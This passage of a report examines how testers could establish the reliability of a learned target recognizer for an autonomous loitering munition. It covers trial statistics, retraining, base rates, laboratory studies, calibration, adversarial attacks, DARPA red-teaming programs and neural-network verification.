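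The munition needs claims of both kinds. Testers could measure how often it overlooks a tank, because a commander may tolerate a failure rate of a few percent. Premature explosions must be much rarer. According to *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), the defense world fields systems with explosives or other energetic materials after analyses have put the probability of catastrophic failure very low, typically below 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 million or 30 million trials, respectively, without a catastrophic failure. If officials wanted the same assurance that the munition would not dive at friendly troops, they would also have to get most of it from evidence other than test flights.

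### Conditions of use

The formula is valid only if testers draw their trials at random from the conditions in which troops will use the munition, and only if the munition stays the same afterward. A batch of mechanical fuzes often meets both requirements closely enough.

The Department of Defense estimates in its guidebook on autonomous systems that weather, terrain, background clutter, enemy action and friendly forces could easily combine into billions or trillions of situations. That makes exhaustive testing impossible, but it would not by itself invalidate the calculation. A pollster can survey a thousand people in a country of any size if she can draw them at random from the whole population. Testers can't sample future battles this way because they have no list to draw from. Sparrow and colleagues reject statistical sampling because the relevant distributions are likely to be unknown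 "even in the absence of an adversary".

The problem is worse against an adversary, who chooses the conditions after the test. Suppose the munition fails on 0.1 percent of flights over open ground but on 20 percent when the vehicles below are under camouflage nets, and nets appear on 1 percent of test flights. Its overall failure rate in testing is then about 0.3 percent, so it has a 41 percent chance of completing 299 flights without a failure. If the enemy then puts nets over all its vehicles, the failure rate in combat is 20 percent, even though the testers' claim was correct for the mix of conditions they flew.

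To protect against this, the testers would need 299 clean flights in each condition, not 299 in total. Five factors with four settings each produce 1,024 conditions, which would require more than 300,000 flights.

Test trials may also not be independent. Three hundred passes over the same tank on the same afternoon provide much less evidence than 300 separate missions, because a shadow or paint scheme that helps the recognizer once will help it every time. Failures in use may be linked too. Sparrow and colleagues warn that munitions carrying the same model may all fail at once. A failure rate of 1 percent might mean that one munition fails in each salvo of a hundred, or that every munition fails in one salvo out of a hundred. Trials of single munitions cannot distinguish between these cases, which pose very different risks for a commander.

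### The effect of retraining

When developers retrain the recognizer, the testers' 299 failure-free flights are evidence about the old model, so on a strict reading the count for the new one starts again at zero. Tate and Sparrow add that the training set has to be representative of what the department will field.

Testers can carry over some evidence from the old version without labeling new images. The new version can fail on an image only if the old one also failed or the two disagree, so its failure rate cannot exceed the old rate plus the rate of disagreement. If both versions give the same answers on 299 fresh images, testers can put disagreement below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Combined with the original trials, that supports a failure rate below 2 percent with at least 90 percent confidence. But the developers presumably retrained because they wanted different answers in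 some cases, and they need new trials for those.

Repeated attempts make a pass less convincing. If each new version has a true failure rate of exactly 1 percent, each has about a 5 percent chance of passing the 299-trial plan by luck. A contractor who retrains and retests 14 times has a better-than-even chance that at least one version passes. The record needs to include the failed attempts, because the evidence is much weaker than it looks to an official who sees only the successful test. Reusing the same test images is worse, because the developers can gradually fit the model to them.

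If the recognizer kept learning in service, even a complete retest would show only how it performed at the time of the test. The Department of Defense guidebook calls such results a snapshot and warns that a system that mostly meets common situations may overwrite what it learned about rare but important ones. Sparrow and colleagues suggest, as one precaution, letting the fielded system learn but not act on what it has learned until people have examined it. Testers would then have a fixed version to test, but the system would adapt more slowly.

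### Rare targets and false alarms

Even with enough trials and a frozen model, an official can misread good error rates. Suppose the recognizer detects 99 percent of valid targets and raises a false alarm on only 1 percent of everything else. It flies over an area where 1 object in 1,000 is a valid target. Among 100,000 objects, the numbers are:

| | Objects | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Valid targets | 100 | 99 |
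| Everything else | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,098 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9 percent, are correct. Since the munition dives on its first alarm, roughly ten out of eleven attacks would be on the wrong thing.

The same recognizer's alarms are correct much more often in a dense armored formation. If 1 object in 10 is a valid target, about 92 percent of alarms are correct. A program that used a balanced test set, with targets in half the images, would report 99 percent. The model is the same in all these cases, so its error rates mean little until someone states how common targets are in the operating envelope.

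If 1 object in 1,000 is a target, a system would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 9,000 for 90 percent of its alarms to be correct. Demonstrating that rate would require testing the system on about 27,000 non-target objects without a single false alarm. Recorded video that resembles the battlefield can supply those objects far more cheaply than flights.

The developers could also raise the recognizer's threshold. If this cut false alarms tenfold but lowered detection to 80 percent, then 44 percent of alarms would be correct and the munition would miss 20 of every 100 targets. Whether that is better depends on the mission, so the commander should decide.

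Training methods do not solve the problem of rare events. Sparrow and colleagues describe a common method in which developers train on roughly equal numbers of positive and negative examples but penalize false alarms more heavily. With few real positives, developers have to reuse the same ones many times, and the model may learn the peculiarities of those examples. Testing on held-back portions of the data, as developers usually do, then has limited value because every portion contains much the same positives.

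### Fewer trials by better design

The department's standard way to reduce testing is to use designed experiments, which vary several factors at once in a planned pattern. Ten factors with two settings each make 1,024 combinations, but a standard design can estimate the effect of each factor and each pair of factors from 128 trials, if interactions among three or more factors are negligible. The method has worked well for military hardware, where engineers can use physics to infer performance between the tested points.

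Tate and Sparrow give four conditions for designed experiments to work. Testers must know which factors matter, there must not be too many, performance must change smoothly between the tested points, and testers must know in advance where it changes abruptly. A learned recognizer can violate all four. Nobody knows beforehand that a shadow across the turret matters, let alone at what distance. Designed experiments can still show the munition's testers that rain or range has a large average effect, which helps set the operating envelope, but they cannot rule out a pocket of failures between the tested points.

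Some researchers would therefore search for the pockets of conditions where failures cluster. Sparrow and colleagues cite a Johns Hopkins tool that concentrates tests where small changes in the inputs produce large changes in the output. The Department of Defense guidebook advises testers to run large batches of cheap tests to rule out conditions where the system will surely fail or easily succeed, and to save expensive trials for the more informative conditions. This finds faults much better than random flights do, but the results no longer estimate how often the weapon fails. Testers who look for failures will see them more often than they would occur in use, and can correct for that only if they know how common each condition is in use.

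Sequential testing, which the guidebook briefly recommends, saves trials because testers can stop once the results are clear enough. In a standard version, the testers might call a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 good and 1 in 100 bad, and accept about a 5 percent risk of rejecting a good munition and the same risk of accepting a bad one. Each failure adds 2.3 to a running score and each clean flight subtracts 0.009. The testers accept the munition if the score reaches −2.94 and reject it if the score reaches +2.94.

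A second failure within the first 185 flights ends the test, so a bad munition is rejected quickly. A munition that never fails still needs 326 flights to pass, and one early failure raises that to 581. Sequential testing therefore saves money mostly on weapons the department should not buy. The stopping rules have to be set before testing begins, because testers who stop whenever the record looks good will pass too many bad munitions.

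### Using earlier evidence

A Bayesian evaluator starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and revises it as results come in. If she initially treats all rates as equally likely, she needs 298 clean flights to put 95 percent probability on a rate below 1 in 100, almost the same number as in the classical calculation. If she also counts tests of an earlier version as equivalent to 200 clean flights, she needs only 98 more.

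The reduction in testing depends entirely on that judgment. If she decides that retraining halved the value of the old tests, the requirement rises from 98 new tests to 198. Someone has to defend the size of the discount, and the program office has an interest in keeping it small. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends Bayesian statistics for combining prior knowledge with new data, but knowledge about a previous model can be wrong where retraining changed it. The method is still better than ignoring old evidence or counting it in full, because it makes the assumption explicit and lets a skeptical official substitute her own figure.

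Reliability-growth models instead use a program's history to project when a system will be good enough. Engineers plot failures as they test and repair the system, then fit a curve and extend it. The guidebook suggests doing this for major failures, loss of control and incorrect decisions. In one common model, total failures after t trials are N(t) = a·t^b, with b below 1 if the system is improving. If a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, the munition has had 16 failures in 400 trials and its current failure rate is 2 percent. The rate is inversely proportional to the square root of t, so reaching 0.2 percent takes a total of 40,000 trials.

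Such curves help a manager see whether a program is stalling. They are weak evidence for approval because they extrapolate from past repairs, and retraining can introduce failures as well as remove them. According to the guidebook, most of the models also ignore changes in the environment. Butler and Finelli had already concluded that life-critical software would require excessive testing even with growth models.

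Even so, Tate and Sparrow argue that a long series of tests in which performance improves and failure modes disappear can give more assurance than a single pass-or-fail test at the end. That seems right for faults whose cause has been identified, but less so for failures that merely stopped appearing after another round of training.

### A license that widens with experience

Another proposal would be for an authority to license a system at first only for specified missions, environments and ways of operating, then extend the license as evidence accumulated. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, a 2016 IDA study by Tate, Grier and colleagues for the Air Force Research Laboratory, makes this proposal and compares approval to a driver's license, which permits certain vehicles and uses without proving that the driver will never crash.

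Their example is a reconnaissance drone that plans its own flight paths. High winds push it off course and distort its speed estimates, which makes trees and buildings more dangerous. The authority might first license the drone for light winds over flat terrain, then for stronger winds or obstructed terrain, but not both together, and finally for general use. The authority could also license remote control by an operator before full autonomy.

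Each license would be based on explicit claims about the system's behavior, evidence for them, and an argument for why the evidence supports them. Tate and colleagues propose scoring that behavior against "normative oracles", which are independent standards of what the system should do. An oracle can count getting stuck on rough ground as a bad result without specifying the best route. Systems that learn would need periodic recertification.

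The Department of Defense guidebook describes a similar method, task-based certification, in which a system is approved only for tasks on which it has proved trustworthy enough. An authority to operate with conditions is already a limited approval of this kind, but it covers only cybersecurity.

A narrow license makes the statistics more reliable, because testers can sample "light winds over flat terrain" far better than "war", but it does not reduce the number of trials needed to support a given claim. Flights without failure in light winds reveal little about performance in strong winds, so showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 at each of four stages could require four sets of 299 trials. Experience in service could supply some of these trials, but only if someone records the outcomes. A reconnaissance drone returns with its data, whereas the munition destroys itself, often with nobody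 in a position to check what it hit. Peacetime flights also involve no enemy trying to fool it.

The comparison with human trainees also has limits. An examiner can pass a driver after a short road test because she already knows a lot about people, including that someone who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will also stop for one in blue. She has no such knowledge about a recognizer. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) calls for evaluators to determine whether an AI that replaces a pilot is at least as safe and capable as a person, including in unforeseen situations. Testers can measure the pilot and the AI in the same trials, but they cannot list the unforeseen situations to include.

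If a new requirement forces a redesign under this scheme, engineers have to make the change and then rebuild the arguments behind any licenses it undermines, which Tate and colleagues call a "double effort". They also acknowledge that existing work offers few concrete ways to combine licenses for separate modules into one for a whole system.

### Judging the decision as well as the outcome

Since trials are scarce, some IDA researchers want to learn more from each one. Sparrow and colleagues divide a machine's decision into perception, reasoning and selection of an action. They argue that testers need instruments inside the system, because mission success alone cannot establish that it is dependable. If a munition flies past a tank, its sensor may have missed the tank, its recognizer may have classified it as a truck, or its software may have identified it correctly and then selected a different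 target. Each fault needs a different repair. Successes need the same scrutiny, because a munition can hit a tank by reacting to the tracks in the mud behind it rather than to the tank itself.

They would also ask whether each shortfall can be fixed. In their example, a radar that uses motion to find vehicles should detect fast ones easily, so a miss means something is broken and engineers can fix it. With slow vehicles, reducing false alarms increases missed detections. Some stationary vehicles look exactly like their background to the radar, and users have to accept those misses. For a learned system, testers have no theory to predict which cases are easy and which are hard.

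Most of the instruments for examining a system's internal workings do not exist yet. A system's internal picture of the world may be nothing like a person's, so testers must translate it before they can compare it with the truth, and they need a standard for what a good internal picture contains. Recording equipment also takes up space, weight and power that other components need. Tate and Sparrow add that a vendor may regard access to the system's internal workings as an attempt to obtain intellectual property that the contract did not cover. Sparrow and colleagues also concede that researchers can assess decisions in a specific scenario but have no general theory for assessing decision quality.

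Tate and Sparrow would also change the aim of testing. They say testers now do the least testing that can support a claim that the system has met its threshold. Borrowing from the philosopher Karl Popper, they propose that officials consider a system dependable to the extent that testers have tried as hard as possible to show that it is undependable and have failed. This approach suits a weapon whose enemies will also try to make it fail. But it does not give the official a failure rate, and she would have to judge how hard the testers tried.

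## Laboratory experiments on learned components

The cheapest way to try as hard as possible to make a recognizer fail is to test it in a laboratory on recorded images. Testers run it on thousands of images, change one thing at a time, such as the ground under the vehicle or the angle of view, and count the wrong answers.

### The Air Force recognizer of 2021

The best-known military example comes from a general's remarks, not a published study. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well at first at finding a single surface-to-surface missile viewed at an oblique angle. The testers then had it look for several missiles using a different sensor, pointed almost straight down.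 Simpson put its accuracy in that second task at "maybe about 25 percent", while its confidence was 90 percent.

The report omits most of what an evaluator would need, including the number of images, the accuracy under the first set of conditions, and what counted as a correct answer. It also does not explain whether 90 percent was an average of the program's scores. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so readers cannot tell which change caused the drop. A later Military Times article says the program scored about 25 percent "in real conditions", but the original report describes a change of input data and does not mention a field trial. The case shows that a military recognizer can be badly overconfident, but not how common this is.

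### Background and change of scene

More recent experiments separate some of these causes. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained networks to identify vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images. This type of radar builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes and works by day or night and in any weather. Shaya ran each experiment three times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

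The first experiment used MSTAR, a public set of 1990s radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Networks now identify these vehicles with about 99 percent accuracy. Shaya blanked out the center of every image, including the vehicle, leaving only a border of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these borders still named the correct vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The ground around each type of vehicle looks similar in the training and test images, so a network can get most answers right without any image of the vehicle. Researchers had reported this flaw in MSTAR as early as 2004.

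A newer dataset has 40 models of civilian vehicle in five different scenes. The paper that introduced it, *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), criticizes MSTAR for its idealized conditions and reports that methods that did well on earlier datasets cannot cope with changes of scene or angle. Shaya trained a network on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on a factory, an urban area and woodland. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 2.5 percent:

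| What the network receives | Held-out images from the training scenes | Images from new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 75.6 | 6.9 |
| Square around the vehicle only | 94.7 | 30.8 |
| Position of the blanked square only | 6.9 | 5.2 |

In the new scenes, the network scored higher with the background removed, so what it had learned about the ground was lowering its score. But removing the background recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. The rest of the drop may have several causes. A typical vehicle's outline box fills only about a third of the square by area, so even the "vehicle only" images contain a good deal of ground. There were also only a quarter as many images from the training scenes as from the test scenes. The scores for familiar scenes are probably somewhat too high, because images of one vehicle from neighboring directions are nearly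 identical and some may be on both sides of the split.

Shaya also tried a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, but it did not solve the problem. This one had learned from about 180,000 radar images. It matched the first network on whole images from familiar scenes but scored 4 to 6 points higher when the vehicle was missing, which means it had learned more from the background. In new scenes, it scored 16.8 percent. The dataset's own benchmark ranks the two networks in the opposite order, with 19.5 percent for the foundation model and 16.5 percent for the other. The ranking therefore seems to depend on details of training, but both networks score too low to satisfy a commander.

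### Viewing angle and missing vehicles

Shaya then varied the depression angle, which is how far below the horizontal the radar looks. Each network trained on 230 images of each vehicle, so networks trained on more angles did not get more data. Networks trained on a single angle scored 83 to 89 percent on held-out images from that angle. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees, and 26 percent at 45 degrees.

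Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. With a gap of 15 degrees between training and test angles, average accuracy was 57.9 percent for networks trained at one angle and 56.3 percent for networks trained at three. Individual results varied widely. A network trained at 30 degrees scored 71 percent at 45 degrees, but one trained at 45 degrees scored only 41.6 percent at 60. An official therefore can't apply a fixed penalty per degree and has to ask for results at each angle the weapon will use. A loitering munition, for example, may see the same vehicle at a shallow angle from a distance and at a steep one from overhead. Its camera may be more or less sensitive to angle than a radar, so its testers would have to repeat the experiment.

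Viewing angle is at least easy to control, because an aircraft can calculate it from its own position and attitude. The operating envelope can therefore be limited to the tested angles, with ordinary software blocking attacks outside them. No comparable instrument measures how closely a scene resembles the training scenes.

Shaya also gave the network images of most vehicles at the test angle but none of a few others. With a 45-degree gap, accuracy on these few vehicles was 9.0 percent, compared with 22.4 percent when no vehicle had images at that angle. The network mistook most images of them for vehicles it had seen at that angle, presumably because it had learned to recognize only those from that angle. A military library is similarly likely to have many pictures of common vehicles and few of an enemy's newest. Adding pictures of the common vehicles could then make the network worse at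 recognizing the new ones.

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, explains that such failures may occur because models rely on correlations that hold within one dataset but not across operating conditions. It adds that a target's radar signature changes with its configuration, materials and camouflage. Shaya's scene and angle experiments used only civilian vehicles, so their percentages do not apply directly to tanks, but the MSTAR result shows the same reliance on background with military vehicles.

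### Camera images of military vehicles

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the task of the imagined munition, which uses a camera. Researchers from European institutes and defense companies tested eight families of publicly available detection models on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. The vehicles included T-72 tanks, infantry fighting vehicles, self-propelled howitzers, cars and vans. The images are not public, so none of the models could have trained on them.

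The models only had to find people and vehicles and draw boxes around them, not distinguish types of vehicle such as tanks and vans. The best model's average precision approached 30 percent, both from the air and from the ground. Testers calculate average precision by varying the model's confidence threshold, plotting precision (the share of detections that are correct) against recall (the share of real objects found), and measuring the area under the curve. A perfect detector scores 100 percent. A score of 30 percent is not the share of objects found, but it does show that the model missed many objects, raised many false alarms, or placed its boxes badly.

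Liezenga and colleagues also trained each model further on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities. This improved results on aerial images but worsened them on images taken from the ground. A program faces the same trade-off when it retrains a recognizer for winter. Small objects in aerial images remained difficult for every model. Larger models generally did better, which is a problem for a munition with a small onboard processor.

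The study has two limits that matter for an approval. All the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so comparing the two viewpoints also means comparing two places with different weather. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial, but they used their military images only for testing. They showed that training on civilian images falls short without measuring how much adding military images would help.

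### Confidence scores

A low accuracy would do less harm if the recognizer's scores fell along with it, because the munition could then hold its attack. The scores often stay high because of how the model calculates them. In a typical network with several classes, the last step takes a raw number z_k for each class k and converts it to a score p_k:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j)

These scores add up to 1 across the classes the developers chose. If the classes are "tank", "truck" and "howitzer", the network has to divide the whole amount among them even when the camera is pointing at a combine harvester. An "other" class helps only if its training examples resemble the objects the munition will encounter.

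A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 90 percent of its answers with a score of 0.9 are correct. To measure this, testers sort the answers into groups with similar scores and compare the average score in each group with the accuracy:

calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / n) · | accuracy_b − average score_b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. If the 2021 recognizer gave every answer a score of about 0.9 and was right a quarter of the time, its calibration error was about 0.65. A munition that dived at any score above 0.8 would then have acted on nearly all the recognizer's mistakes.

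Developers have a simple repair called temperature scaling. They divide every z_k by a constant T before applying the formula, and choose T so that the scores match the accuracy on a held-out set of images. A T above 1 makes the scores less extreme but doesn't change which class scores highest. On the overhead missile images, this might have lowered the program's average score to about 25 percent, in line with its accuracy, without correcting any of its errors. The repair also depends on having images from the new conditions. If the developers had chosen T using only oblique images, on which the program did well, they would have had little reason to change the scores.

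Simpson blamed the failure on the wrong training data. More overhead images would probably have made the program more accurate on such images, but would not have fixed its overconfidence at the next new angle. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023), a survey with an author from the Army Research Laboratory, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that help explain this. One comes from variation in the world that no amount of data removes, as when a tank and a truck look the same through heavy dust. The other comes from a lack of knowledge that more data can reduce, as when the developers had no overhead images. An ordinary confidence score does not separate the two, yet they call for different responses. In dust the munition might fly closer, while at an untested angle it should probably not attack.

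### Detecting unfamiliar input

Developers can add a detector that makes the recognizer abstain when it estimates that an image is unlike the training data. One method is to train several networks separately and abstain when they disagree. This can fail if the networks all learned the same shortcut from the same images, because they may then agree on the wrong answer.

Another method measures distance. Just before its final step, a network reduces each image x to a list of numbers f(x), called features. The developers calculate the average features μ_k for each class in the training data and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary. For a new image, the detector calculates

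D(x) = min over k of (f(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_k)

and the recognizer abstains if D is above a set limit. D is small if the image resembles at least one known class. The weakness is that the features come from the same training as the recognizer. If the network never learned to represent what distinguishes a new vehicle from a T-72, the two will have similar features and the detector will let the image through.

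A detector's performance depends heavily on what its testers count as unfamiliar. *GEPC* (2026) describes a radar test in which patches of open sea are familiar and patches containing a ship are not. The detector uses an image-generating model without retraining it on radar images. This is a sensible first test, but noticing a ship on empty water requires a much coarser distinction than recognizing that one armored vehicle among many is of an unknown type. Detectors generally do worse the more closely unfamiliar images resemble the training data, and on a battlefield the images that resemble it are often the dangerous ones. No published detection rates for unfamiliar armored vehicles in drone imagery had been found by early December 2026, so a program would have to measure them itself.

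It would need two figures, the share of unfamiliar objects that the detector catches and the share of familiar ones that it wrongly rejects. In the earlier example of an area where 1 object in 1,000 is a valid target, the recognizer raised 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones. If all the false alarms come from unfamiliar objects, and a detector catches 80 percent of these and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the real targets, about 94 correct alarms and 200 false ones remain. This one added component would raise the share of correct alarms from 9 percent to 32 percent, a large improvement, but about two out of three attacks would still be on the wrong object.

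Abstaining also reduces capability. In Shaya's scene-change test, every test image came from an unfamiliar scene, so a perfect detector would have rejected all of them, and a munition that relied on it would never have attacked. That is the right behavior for a recognizer with 22.8 percent accuracy, but it leaves the service with a weapon that works only on sandstone and bare soil. Testers should therefore report how often the recognizer classifies an image, as well as how often its classifications are correct. Designers also have to decide what the munition does after the recognizer abstains, since a munition with no data link can't receive instructions from its operator and will eventually run out of fuel.

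### Deliberate deception

In an evasion attack, someone alters an object or its image so that the model gives the wrong answer. Formally, the attacker looks for a change δ, within some size limit, for which h(x + δ) differs from h(x). Smith and colleagues note that people often cannot see such changes, and that the model's wrong answers often come with high confidence. A high confidence threshold therefore offers little protection. One of their examples is a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hides its wearer from software that detects people. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data instead. In another of their examples, a model trained on tampered images misreads a stop sign that has a particular sticker on it. Ordinary tests would miss this flaw because the model behaves normally when the sticker is absent.

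Changing an image file is much easier than changing a vehicle, because a pattern on a real vehicle has to work at different distances and angles, in changing light and through dust. Many experiments also give the attacker full knowledge of the model, which an enemy may not have. RAND, a research organization that studied attacks on military AI, calls digital delivery and full knowledge of the model a best case for the attacker. A success rate measured under those conditions is more like an upper estimate for that attack on that model than a forecast for combat. RAND also cautions that success rates apply only to the model tested, and that its own study explored only a few of the possible combinations of attack and model.

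A fair test also needs a comparison. If a recognizer misses 60 percent of vehicles with a specially designed pattern, testers should check how many it misses with a random pattern of the same size, or under an ordinary camouflage net. If it misses 60 percent of those too, it generally handles unfamiliar appearances poorly, and the enemy needs no expertise to exploit that. Shaya's results are a reason to take this possibility seriously, since moving a vehicle to new ground was enough to defeat the network most of the time.

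The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early research for the department, has run two programs on these problems. The first was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). DARPA's *GARD*, the program's web page, explains that existing defenses tend to work only against particular attacks, and that the program sought defenses against broad categories of attack. The page lists four public products:

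- Armory, a virtual testbed for repeatable evaluations of defenses;
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for attacking and defending models;
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying how physical patches affect object detectors in real settings;
- a set of deliberately simple "test dummy" defenses from Google Research for people to practice on.

According to DARPA (2021), researchers can use Armory to test a defense against known attacks, then change the scenario to see whether it still works. This helps expose defenses that succeed only in their inventors' own tests. The toolbox, which began outside GARD, also covers poisoning and the theft of models or data. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that GARD was due to wind down in fiscal year 2024 and that DARPA had given some of its tools to the department's Chief Digital and AI Office. GARD may have built state-of-the-art defenses, as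 a DARPA official told the outlet, but the four public products are mainly test equipment. They help a program run better experiments but don't show that any weapon would pass them.

The second program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, for AI in operational systems. DARPA's web page *SABER* acknowledges that nobody has practically demonstrated the known attacks in operational settings, and that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". For an approving official, this means that the laboratory attacks may not work in the field, but other attacks might. Nathaniel Bastian, the program manager, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that research has focused too much on the model, when an enemy could also manipulate the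 surroundings, the sensors, the data pipeline or the communication links.

DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a single 24-month phase. After four months of planning, the red team is to spend nine months on exercises against uncrewed ground vehicles, then repeat them against drones. DOT&E is one of the program's partners, so the methods could reach operational testers directly. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems. If the schedule started around then, the ground exercises would last until about March 2027. No results were public by early December 2026.

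### Laboratory results in an approval

Laboratory tests are well suited to comparing versions of a model, because both versions can run on the same images. Suppose a retrained recognizer corrects 60 of the old version's errors on 1,000 independent images and makes 20 new ones. If the two versions were equally accurate, the 80 changed answers should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 60 to 20 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. The official can be confident that the new version is better on images like these. She should still ask to see the 20 new errors, because they may all fall in one important category, such as ambulances.

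The tests can also locate a weakness precisely enough for engineers to act on it. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, plotted where an example detector for drone video made errors and found that most were near the edges of the picture. A program with that result could have the aircraft center an object before classifying it, then repeat the test.

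What they cannot supply is a failure rate in combat. If w is the share of targets that the enemy leaves in familiar scenes, the overall accuracy of Shaya's network would be

accuracy = 96.8·w + 22.8·(1 − w)

which is 89 percent if w is 0.9 and 30 percent if w is 0.1. The experiment gives the two accuracies, but the enemy has a large say in w, as with the camouflage nets.

Bad laboratory results deserve more weight than good ones. A recognizer that fails on clean recorded images from a new angle is unlikely to do better from that angle in smoke, so an accrediting official has good reason to exclude the angle from the operating envelope. If the recognizer succeeds, she has a reason to pay for flight tests. Seif and colleagues similarly treat laboratory results as one part of a "body of evidence" that grows from development through fielding.

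They also suggest that contractors share higher-level summaries with the government, because contractors hold most of the development evidence and usually regard it as proprietary. Summaries would be better than nothing, but a single accuracy figure is not enough. Shaya's two networks had the same accuracy on MSTAR, 99.1 percent, and only testing them on images without vehicles showed that one relied more on the background. An official who can't get the contractor's data could still ask for that test, or have government testers run it on their own images.

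## Mathematical proof, runtime monitors and safety cases

Laboratory tests show how a recognizer handles the images that testers chose, but an approving official also has to worry about the images they didn't choose, and running more trials reduces that uncertainty only slowly. Engineers can instead try to prove that a network obeys a rule for every input in some range, or let a simpler program override the learned one when it approaches a limit. They can also present their evidence as an argument, so that a reviewer can see which claims depend on assumptions.

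### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification of a neural network starts with a property, which consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. If X is the set of inputs of interest and Y is the set of acceptable outputs, the claim is

for every x in X, h(x) is in Y

A program called a solver looks for a counterexample, meaning an input in X whose output is not in Y. It may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time. A proof is much stronger evidence than 299 flights without a failure, because it covers every input in X, so there is no failure rate to estimate.

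For images, the usual property is local robustness. Engineers take a photograph x₀ of a tank that the recognizer classifies correctly, and let X be the set of all images in which each pixel differs from the corresponding pixel in x₀ by at most a small amount ε. If the solver proves that the recognizer answers "tank" for every image in X, no attacker can change the answer for that photograph by altering each pixel by ε or less, but the proof does not apply to any other photograph.

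A network with two neurons can illustrate the search. In many networks, each neuron adds up weighted inputs to get a number z and outputs max(0, z). Suppose the input x lies between −1 and 1, the two neurons are a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and the output is y = a + b. The engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The crudest method finds the range of each neuron separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so the method can only establish that y is at most 2, and the proof fails. The true maximum is 1, because a and b are never both positive, but this method ignores that connection.

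The solver can split the problem into two cases. If x is positive, b is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is negative, a is 0 and y is again at most 1, which completes the proof. Splitting always succeeds eventually for networks of this type, but n neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

Straight-line bounds often avoid the splitting. If z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

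max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

In the example, this gives a ≤ (x + 1)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding them cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1, so the solver does not need to split the problem into cases. The best solvers compute such bounds for the whole network on a graphics processor and split only where the bounds are too loose to settle the question. When the bounds settle one case, the solver can skip all of its subcases.

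### From collision avoidance to images

The standard test problem is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace a very large table of advisories. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five numbers that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories, such as a sharp left turn. One rule is that if another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, the network must not report that there is no conflict. Engineers can write this rule in exact terms because every input is a physical quantity with a range.

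Ten such properties, applied to the 45 networks, make 186 problems in an annual competition for solvers. The earliest attempts took from seconds to days per problem, and some never finished. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three tools could by then solve all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47. A counterexample is also useful because it gives engineers an exact encounter to examine.

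Even a proved property covers only one advisory at one moment. Whether two aircraft avoid a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft respond. Sasaki et al. (2026) describe a separate competition for such closed-loop problems, in which the solver must track the network and the vehicle together over time.

Solvers can now handle some much larger networks. In Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the problems range from ACAS Xu, with 13,000 parameters per network, and even smaller networks to VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million. A tool called α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. Its 2025 results on five of the benchmarks were:

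| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

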